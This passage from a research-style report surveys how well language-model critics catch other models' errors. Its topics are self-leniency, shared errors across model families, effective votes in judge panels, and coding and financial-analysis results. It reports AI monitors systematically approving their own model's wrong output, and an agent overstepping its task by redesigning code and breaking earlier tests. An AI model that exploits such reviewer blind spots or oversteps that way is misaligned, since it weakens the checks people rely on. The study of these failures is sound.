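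In the example with 20 wrong projections out of 100, suppose the critic also rejects 20% of the 80 sound ones. It then accepts 64 sound projections and 6 wrong ones, which raises the share of sound projections from 80% to 91.4%, a gain of 11.4 points. If the critic shares errors with the specialist, it accepts 11 wrong ones. That share is then 85.3%, and the gain is 5.3 points, less than half as large.

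Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the specialist kept trying until the critic accepted an answer. When Lu and colleagues ran this procedure on 144 pairings, with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

Among 21 models that had been through the later stages of training, gains from review were smallest when a model reviewed its own answers, larger when it reviewed answers from other models in its family, and generally largest when it reviewed answers from another family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The more closely the specialist's written solutions resembled the critic's own, the more wrong answers the critic accepted.

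Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4%, but the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-review. They became much better at reviewing answers from other model families.

This may be partly because reasoning models have already reviewed their answers. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The same model has therefore often already checked a Qwen3 answer once without catching the errors left in it, and a second check is likely to miss them too.

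The comparison of gains isn't entirely fair. A strong model reviewing itself starts from accurate answers, while its average gain from reviewing other families includes answers from much weaker models, which leave more room for improvement. If a specialist is right 95% of the time, no critic can raise its accuracy by more than 5 points. The rate of accepting wrong answers isn't limited in this way, but it can rise simply because a strong specialist's remaining errors are harder to spot. The family labels are also rough, since all four DeepSeek models in the study were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further on output from its own model.

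Gains also varied by task, and were larger for maths and logic than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as supplying it. In a revenue projection, a critic with the same gaps as the specialist may catch arithmetic errors but miss that the projection leaves out a new competitor.

Different models also tend to find different faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models.

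### General leniency and leniency towards one's own errors

A critic that approves most of its own model's mistakes may be lenient towards other models too. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated this general leniency from leniency towards a model's own answers. They tested six small, freely available models on questions about medical images. When the models reviewed their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

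The researchers then collected wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge every one, without saying which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgements. An invented example with two models shows why the full grid is necessary:

| | Wrong answers from model A | Wrong answers from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by critic A | 80% | 60% |
| Accepted by critic B | 40% | 50% |

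Each critic is especially lenient towards its own model's errors. Critic A accepts more of A's errors than B's, while critic B accepts more of B's than A's. Critic A is more lenient overall, but that alone can't explain why it accepts one model's errors more often than the other's. If A's errors were just more convincing, critic B would also accept more of them than of B's.

Jin and colleagues' regression does this for all six models at once. It estimates how lenient each critic is, how convincing each model's errors are, and how much the dataset and the individual question matter. It then estimates how much more likely a critic is to accept a wrong answer if its own model wrote it.

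All six models were more lenient toward their own errors than toward comparable errors by other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting. If a critic accepts half of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 90%.

A model might favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. The researchers tested this using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The models favoured their own correct answers, and favoured their own wrong answers by a further 7.1 percentage points on average. This extra preference was 26 points for Gemma-4 but close to zero or negative for three of the others, so general self-preference probably explains part of the effect.

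The critics judged each answer in a fresh session, so starting a new conversation doesn't remove this leniency. It may help when a model can recognise an error but misses it because the error is in its own output. According to Han, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A new conversation doesn't help a model that misreads an image, because it will misread the image again.

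Hiding the specialist's answer doesn't solve this either. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Likewise, a critic that works out its own revenue range before seeing the projection will still set the range too high if it overlooks the same acquisition.

What did help was a narrower question. The researchers' procedure, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout and has three steps:

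1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, a separate call writes a neutral question about the visible detail that would decide between them.
2. Another call looks at the image and answers only that question, without seeing either answer.
3. A last call decides which answer the observation supports. The original answer stands only if the observation supports it.

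This procedure accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method tested. It also rejected more correct answers, so Youden's J rose only from about 0.16 to 0.22, which is still poor. But the result shows that a critic that runs on the same model as the specialist can improve if its verdict depends on a specific observation. In the acquisition example, a separate call could ask only how much of last year's growth came from companies bought during the year.

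In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about ordinary images. The odds ratios may therefore be quite different for larger models reviewing text.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In early 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on information the model wouldn't normally have. The experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model that was already right never got the chance to change its mind. When Huang and colleagues removed this help, accuracy fell:

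| Model and type of question | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The models couldn't reliably identify which of their answers were wrong, and asking them to look for problems led them to change correct ones. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

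Another apparent gain came from a weak original prompt. On a task that required writing text that included a given set of words, self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. A builder who sees a critic improve a specialist should therefore try moving the critic's instructions into the specialist's prompt.

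Many models now check their work while solving a problem, as the phrases in Qwen3's solutions show, so it is no longer fair to say that models can't correct themselves. For the same reason, a separate round of self-review may add little. Agents also now have more access to outside information, such as test results and source documents, and Huang and colleagues' negative result applied only to review without such information.

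Outside information can make a critic useful even when it runs on the same model as the agent. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic received the correct answers to past questions and wrote critiques, which an agent on the same model consulted when answering new questions. The best arrangement raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points across six models, including GPT-5. This was 4.6 points more than the agent gained from seeing past questions and answers without critiques. The critics sometimes kept their own wrong understanding even when given the correct answer, but requiring them to restate that answer before explaining it reduced the problem.

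Without such information, review can still make answers worse. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of review and revision on their medical questions, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the critic had approved them. With MirageCheck as the critic, accuracy stayed at about 41%, so better review prevented the decline but didn't improve accuracy.

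### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model named Claudius in charge of a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

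Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which lost the shop the full revenue from a sale. It turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager.

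The manager and the shopkeeper also missed the same legal problem. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Anthropic attributes the manager's weaknesses partly to the model it shared with the shopkeeper, and suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems. If so, a manager from another developer might also have been generous, since other developers train their models to be helpful too. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because nobody tried a manager on a different model, and the shopkeeper received new tools and instructions and a newer model during the same period.

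The refunds show the risk of building a critic around one known failure. The staff had noticed too many discounts, and discounts fell, but the same generosity continued through refunds. A check on the total value given away in discounts, refunds, credits and free items would have caught this.

One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Its prices went up, and its delivery estimates became longer and more realistic. Like the narrow question in MirageCheck, the checks brought in evidence that didn't depend on the model's judgement.

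### A stronger relative or a weaker outsider

An outsider isn't necessarily a better critic than a relative. Rajput and colleagues had three OpenAI models check a small Qwen model's answers to hard maths problems. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted 5–9%. All three were outsiders, so the difference came from their ability.

The better critics also rejected some correct answers. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, although only 39% were wrong. Based on these figures, about 80% of its rejections were right, and it wrongly rejected about 15% of the correct answers. Rajput and colleagues consider this expensive because each rejection sends the problem to a larger model. For a team that mainly wants to avoid errors, the extra rejections could be worthwhile.

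The specialist's ability also matters. On easier maths problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from one 28 times as large. Both specialists came from the same family, so the gap is probably due to the better specialist making subtler mistakes. A high miss rate may therefore mean that the critic is too weak for the work, rather than that it shares the specialist's errors. If so, changing to another weak model won't help.

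Rajput and colleagues didn't test a strong critic from the specialist's own family against a weaker outsider, and neither did the other studies described here. Lu and colleagues' results favour outsiders on average, but they don't show how much extra ability would make up for a family relationship. The earlier arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Suppose 20 projections are wrong, and a weak outsider misses 40% of them whatever their cause, so 8 get through. A strong relative misses only 10% of unshared errors but 80% of shared ones:

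| Shared errors among the 20 | Missed by the strong relative | Missed by the weak outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 8 |

The relative is better if fewer than about 9 of the 20 errors are shared. If its extra ability also helped with shared errors, so that it missed only 50% of them, it would be better with up to 15 shared errors.

A builder can often avoid this choice by using an outsider as capable as the specialist, though the two will still share some errors, because capable models from different developers make similar mistakes. To compare two candidates, the builder can test both on a mix of sound work and errors the specialist really made, and count the errors each one misses. Adding errors of similar difficulty from other models would help show why a candidate does badly. If it misses many errors from both sources, it is probably too weak or too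 lenient. If it misses mainly the specialist's errors, it probably makes the same mistakes as the specialist. Twenty errors are too few for a close comparison, since the difference between missing 6 and missing 9 could easily be luck.

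## Whether a second model or a panel is worth its cost

Suppose a team already has one critic and the budget for a second review of each projection. Two reviews usually find more errors than one does, whichever model does the second, so doing better than a single review isn't evidence for using a different model. A useful test would compare a second review by a different model with a second review by the same model, at the same cost.

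### Two reviews by one model or by two

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Tae-Eun Song made this comparison using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors (150 in total), such as a false fact or a contradiction. Song tried ten ways of reviewing them. In four, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the original conversation or in a fresh session. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash did the review, with or without the user's original request. Each method reviewed every piece three times. Song excluded 44 of the 900 sessions because the calls had failed or the records might not have been genuine model output.

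| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude in a fresh session, then GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The first Claude review found 56 errors. A second Claude review found 8 more, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. The 14-point difference between the two pairs is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points). But on the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 found by Claude and GPT-5.4 together, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

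GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differs from Claude or because it is a better reviewer, and this design can't separate the two. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews combined. Replacing a weaker review with a stronger one can raise the total even if the stronger model misses many of the same errors. Separating the explanations would require GPT-5.4 to write 30 pieces too, and both models to review all 60. Claude should be the more useful second reviewer of GPT-5.4's work if difference matters most, while GPT-5.4 should be more useful on both sets if only ability matters.

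The weaker outside models did not have GPT-5.4's advantage over Claude. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash found an average of 24% of the errors per review and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 29%, compared with 27% for Claude and 40% for GPT-5.4. The type of work may also matter, since all six cross-model methods scored higher than all four same-model methods on tutorials, but Claude in a fresh session scored highest on code.

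The 14-point gain is best treated as a rough estimate. The published pair includes the best of Claude's three runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Software matched findings to planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords. Because 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the best run were in English, it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The comparison also equalises the number of reviews but not their price. When Song repeated the analysis on older public data, in which models had checked their own answers, the mixed pair caught only 0.5 points more errors than two same-model reviews, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

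Outside reviewers can also raise new false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because it hadn't seen that tool or feature in training. Both counts come from an unchecked keyword search. A critic of revenue projections could make the same mistake about a subsidiary that the company bought after the critic's training data ended. Requiring the critic to search the accounts before calling anything nonexistent would prevent many of these objections.

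### A developer's log

In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the developer paddo describes 51 reviews over five weeks in which Codex, Grok or Gemini checked code that Claude had already reviewed. Of these, 29 found at least one serious bug, including a refund that the software counted twice after a payment timeout.

There was no control in which Claude reviewed the same code a second time. Since the second Claude review in Song's experiment found errors the first had missed, another Claude review would probably have found some of these bugs too. The 29 reviews covered only about ten code changes, and 12 of the reviews were of a single large change. Some of the bugs were in code added after Claude's review. Claude, whose work was under review, decided which findings were real and rejected about a quarter of them, so the count depends on its judgment.

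The same post has better evidence that running the same model again can be useless. In paddo's own coding trials, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

### Equal budgets in mathematics

*EULER* (2026) compares ways of organising agents to solve mathematical problems, with the same limits on tokens, tools and computing cost. A single agent reached an average of 9.6 solutions. Several copies of one model in separate roles reached 11.1, and a team that used different models to propose, criticise and verify ideas reached 12.8. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came without a second model. Some of the rest may have come from different models proposing ideas rather than from criticism.

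*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes agents searching for a proof of an open problem. In three of twelve cases, a Gemini verifier approved an attempt that a GPT verifier rejected, so a system with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution three times. Adding the GPT verifier clearly helped, but it never approved any attempt, so it would have blocked all three without the Gemini verifier. This result is ambiguous in the same way as Song's.

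The best evidence that using different models helps comes from a task where models solve problems independently. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared the most common answer from a group of models with the most common answer from repeated attempts by one model. With the number of answers and the average accuracy held equal, the mixed group was right 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more often. The test used only 30 competition problems, each with a single answer that software could compare. A revenue projection has no such answer, though two models could independently calculate last year's growth excluding acquisitions.

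### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel is a group of models that each give a verdict, and the majority decides. Its value depends on how often the models are wrong about the same items. This can be measured by scoring each model 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right. The correlation between two models' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items.

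The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average score would be as steady as the panel's. The derivation uses variance, a measure of how widely a number varies around its average:

1. Suppose each judge's score has variance *v*. The average score of *n* independent judges then has variance *v*/*n*.
2. For *k* judges whose scores have correlation *r*, the variance of the total is *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv*. The second term comes from pairs of judges that err together.
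3. Dividing the total by *k* to get the average divides its variance by *k*², which gives *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.
4. Setting this equal to *v*/*n* and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

With nine judges and a mean correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.128, so the panel is worth 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, five judges would be worth 1.95 votes and a hundred would be worth 2.52. A panel of any size would be worth less than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56. The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated, so it only approximates real panels.

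The figures for nine judges come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli tested models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the four tasks had 1,000 items. In two, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tasks, and the most common label counted as correct. In the fourth, the judges chose the better of two answers to a user's request.

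| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing a hypothesis | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat the best judge on only one task, by 0.2 points. But a builder needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best. On the first task, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was still better than a judge picked at random.

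Kohli also tried two other ways of counting the votes. One gave more weight to more accurate judges, and the other estimated each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes. The best reliable result closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Changing the weights can't help when every judge is wrong. This happened on 51 items in the first task, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even unanimous answers from the nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time. When only two judges are right, the weights would have to favour those two on that item but not on items where they are wrong.

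Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different families. With a much larger panel of 32 models, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on similar tasks. In small panels, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but they used the correct labels to choose the replacements.

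A panel can have few effective votes and still beat every member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, each with three different prompts, whether online product descriptions supported stated details such as colour. The 21 combinations had only about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority was right 95.0% of the time and no single combination did better. The scoring favours the panel, because when the panel agreed with a product's existing label (89% of cases), the researchers usually accepted the label without a human check. Three votes from different model families gave 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for three prompts on one family.

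The formula also helps explain another of Liu's results. Four different models reached 70.0% accuracy on the 30 competition problems, while 32 attempts by one model reached 43.3%. The average correlation between errors was 0.47 between models from different families and 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model. At those values, four different models count as 1.66 votes, and 32 attempts by one model count as only 1.45. Liu also notes that such a panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability.

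### From short texts to long work

Studies of short texts can show whether models from different developers tend to be wrong about the same items, and whether a majority vote corrects those errors. Their results apply fairly directly to a panel that only labels each projection "sound" or "wrong". However, the human labels in Kohli's study are uncertain. On the first task, at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, so some shared errors may reflect a different but reasonable reading of the sentences. On those 179 items the panel was worth 2.67 votes, higher but still far below nine.

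Critics of long documents return lists of faults, which a team can combine instead of taking a vote, so the effective number of votes doesn't show how many more errors a second critic would find. In Song's main comparison, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 planted errors, of which 35 were found by both models and 50 by only one. Requiring both to agree would have discarded most of these correct findings. Combining the lists also keeps both models' false alarms. On average, about 70% of the findings in a review by either model matched no planted error, although some of those may have been real faults.

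Reviewers miss the same errors in long work too. The two reviews together missed 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 if they had been independent. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two more. Some of the rest may be hard for any reviewer to notice.

### When a different kind of judge makes the same errors

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a critic that works differently is more likely to make different mistakes. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All five models scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared those scores with people's.

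For each decision model, the researchers took the 12 errors it was most confident about on each of seven sets of texts, or 84 errors per model. Three language models judged Jev's 84 items, and 96.0% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of these may not be clear errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges might also have interpreted the criteria the same way because the instructions left out conventions that the human raters followed. In that case, clearer criteria would help more than another judge.

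The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, and in most comparisons they weren't significantly more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated the effect of letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and pass the rest to a language model. On most of the nine sets of texts, this could match the best language model's accuracy for less than half its cost. But it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the confidence threshold was chosen using the correct answers. If a cheap judge makes the same mistakes as an expensive one, it can replace the expensive one, but using both corrects few additional errors.

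### What else the money could buy

For some questions, running tests is better than any kind of model review. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged 3,241 computer programs, of which 80.4% were correct. The majority verdict was right 82.4% of the time, barely better than approving every program. The best single judge reached 87.2%, and running a fifth of each program's tests reached 87.6%. A test run took 49 milliseconds, while a model's verdict took 5.72 seconds. The comparison favours the tests, because a program counted as correct only if it passed the full set from which that fifth was drawn.

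Shu also counted the test result as one vote in the panel, replacing a randomly chosen model's vote. The swap can change the outcome only when the models split four to three, and accuracy rose only to 84.3%. So if a test can settle a question, its result should decide the answer rather than count as one vote.

For errors that no test can detect, improving the existing critic may be cheaper than adding more critics. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of known bugs that code reviewers caught under different setups. Instructions to explore the code more raised that share by up to 5.8 percentage points and cost 10% more. Using several agents raised it by 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost. The choice of model mattered more than either change. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

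A repeat review by the same model can also help. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), four models criticised and revised their own code reviews, and all four then found more of the known bugs. GPT-5.2, which did best on the first attempt, gained only 3 to 6 points, which could have been due to chance. The others gained 6 to 13 points.

Repeated calls may work better as independent reviews than as successive rounds. In Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three independent reviews gave an F1 of 0.393, compared with 0.303 for successive rounds. F1 combines precision and catch rate, and is low if either is low. The calls can also use different prompts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller models came close to the best ones at checking proofs when each call used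 a specialised prompt.

The price of the calls is often a minor part of the cost. The 267,246 judgements in *SynthAVE* cost $290.50, or about a tenth of a cent each, though reviewing a long document costs much more. People's time is usually more expensive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projections are wrong and the first critic has caught 60 of them. In this invented example, checking a flag costs $50 and the calls for a second review of all the projections cost $200:

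| Second review | Extra errors caught | Extra false alarms | Net value if each error costs $2,000 | Net value if each error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same critic | 6 | 30 | $10,000 | −$800 |
| Different critic | 14 | 60 | $24,100 | −$1,100 |

The different critic is the better choice when errors are expensive. When errors are cheap, the team should buy neither the different critic nor the repeat review, because both lose money. The different critic loses more because people have to check more flags.

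### Choosing the next check

The evidence supports working through the options in this order:

1. **Use a test** if ordinary code or a document can settle the question.
2. **Strengthen the critic** if it misses many errors of all kinds. Start with its instructions and its access to evidence, then try a more capable model.
3. **Add a different critic** if the present one keeps missing the same errors. It should be about as capable as the present one and preferably from another developer.
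4. **Repeat the review** if the critic catches an error in some runs and misses it in others, and no equally capable outsider is available. Each repeat should be a fresh session.

To decide between the last two, a team can run the critic three more times on errors it missed. Suppose it missed 40 errors and catches 25 of them at least once in the new runs. The critic can catch those 25, and repeat reviews will find many of them. The team can then try the other 15 on a different model. If that model also misses them, a larger panel is unlikely to help, and the team needs new evidence, a new test or a person who knows the subject.

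## What critics caught in realistic work

Most of the experiments described so far gave critics exam questions, short texts or planted errors. In daily use, critics review longer work that has no planted errors and that the specialist has often already checked. Reports from 2026 cover conditions closer to daily use, and their results range from barely better than guessing to more than 90% success. Much of that range comes from differences in what the reports counted.

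### Code that had passed its author's own tests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* probably contains the hardest published test of critics. Ten coding agents worked through 280 chains of 20 requests, which the researchers built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request began a new conversation but built on whatever code the previous one had left. After each request, a grader ran hidden tests and didn't tell the agent the result.

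The researchers then used this code to test the same ten models as critics. For each agent, they paired each of 109 wrong implementations with a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which agent had written each one. The errors were natural ones made by current models, and the pairing meant that a critic couldn't do well just by recognising which agents were better.

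For each review, the critic worked in a fresh copy of the project, where it could read the code and write and run tests. It had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time. It then accepted the code, rejected it or abstained.

| Critic | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
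| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

Overall, the critics were right 53% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. Seven critics accepted most of the wrong code. The three GPT critics were strict, but they rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. J is lower for the two GLM models than the other columns imply because some reviews ended without a verdict.

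GPT-6 Astra rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in 8.6% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each version would have achieved 25%. The model's other figures imply that it reversed those verdicts in about 7% of pairs and gave both versions the same verdict in roughly 84%. Its verdicts therefore depended mostly on something the two versions had in common, such as the request, and hardly at all on whether the code worked.

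Half of the items in this experiment were wrong, but in the chains only 8.6% of the agents' submissions failed the tests for the request they had just worked on. If the critics' rates stayed the same at that level, 1,000 submissions would give these results:

| Critic | Errors caught, of 86 | Sound submissions flagged, of 914 | Flags that are right | Errors among passed submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
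| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 71 | 22% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51 | 534 | 9% | 8.4% |

GPT-6 Astra would catch more than half of the errors, but it would also reject so much sound code that the submissions it passed would be hardly more reliable than unreviewed ones.

One reason for these poor results is that the agents that wrote the code had already tested it. They ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the failures came after a clean test run. The wrong code therefore contained many errors that their tests had missed.

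The critics' own tests were little better. The critics ran the code in at least 94% of reviews, but even Opus 5.5's tests distinguished the wrong version from the correct one only 12.8% of the time. In an earlier experiment, four models wrote tests from the written request alone, and the project developers' correct implementation passed those tests in only 30–56% of cases. A test written by a model checks the code against that model's reading of the request, which may be wrong.

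Many of the errors were also outside the feature the agent was working on. The most common cause of failure was breaking something that used to work. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to let users combine a project's decorators (code that wraps a function to change what it does). It looked through the project's history, decided there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them. The redesign broke two tests from a request it had handled earlier. A critic that checks only the new feature would approve such a change.

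Some of the code labelled wrong may have been acceptable. Among 4,787 failed requests, a model re-ran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. If the same share of wrong code in the review experiment was mislabelled, and Opus 5.5 rejected it no more often than other correct code, Opus 5.5's J would be about 0.18 instead of 0.15, so bad labels explain little of the result.

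The experiment also adds to the evidence that critics are lenient towards their own model's work. The GPT critics accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other authors'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, 14–34% compared with 45–61% of other authors'. Giving a GPT critic another model's code to review would therefore raise both its catch rate and its false alarm rate. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other authors'.

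### What a reliable verdict is worth

The researchers also tested what happens when the agent gets a correct verdict. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its code. The hidden tests determined when this message was sent, so by the standard of those tests there were no missed failures or false alarms.

The agents completed about 95% of single requests when given verified code to build on. They completed an average of 51% of the chains when left alone, counting a chain as completed if its final code passed every test. With the message, the average rose to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance.

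The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent ever broke working code by 3 to 9 percentage points, and they added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

In a separate experiment with five models, a single message led to a successful repair in only 29–45% of cases. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3–12% of the time, compared with 23–31% when the error remained. Part of this difference may arise because errors that are easy to repair also tend to occur in easier parts of a project.

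With two of the models, the researchers repeated the message after each failed repair. Over eight rounds, the share of errors repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little improvement after the fourth round. A single message naming the failing tests worked as well as about three rounds of the bare message. The agent had already judged its code correct, and the name of a failing test gave it a fact to check.

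Occasional false alarms did little harm. The researchers randomly rejected some correct submissions, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

So a critic that is sometimes wrong can still help a coding agent, as long as it catches enough errors. Opus 5.5 would have sent the message after fewer than a quarter of the failures. If the gain is proportional to the catch rate, review by Opus 5.5 would add about 2 points instead of 8, and its false alarms could cancel much of that gain.

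### 522 sessions of financial analysis

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a commercial system made by Isotopes AI, where all five researchers work. The system has more than 50 agents, some of which plan an analysis, some write code to fetch and process the data, and others act as critics. Any critic can send work back for another attempt, and the critics run on models from different providers than the agents they review.

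The researchers sorted 522 customer sessions by how they ended:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| No critic intervened, and the user didn't reject the result | 130 |
| The system recovered after objections from the code critic | 337 |
| The system recovered after objections from the chart critic | 7 |
| The system recovered after objections from the output critic | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

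The first four rows total 481 sessions, or 92.1%, which the researchers report as the success rate. They count the other 392 sessions, in which a critic intervened or the user rejected the result, as errors.

Nobody checked whether the drafts the critics rejected were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. They argue that the process corrects itself, because a critic that wrongly rejects sound work will eventually approve a later attempt. But they count such a session as one where the critic caught an error.

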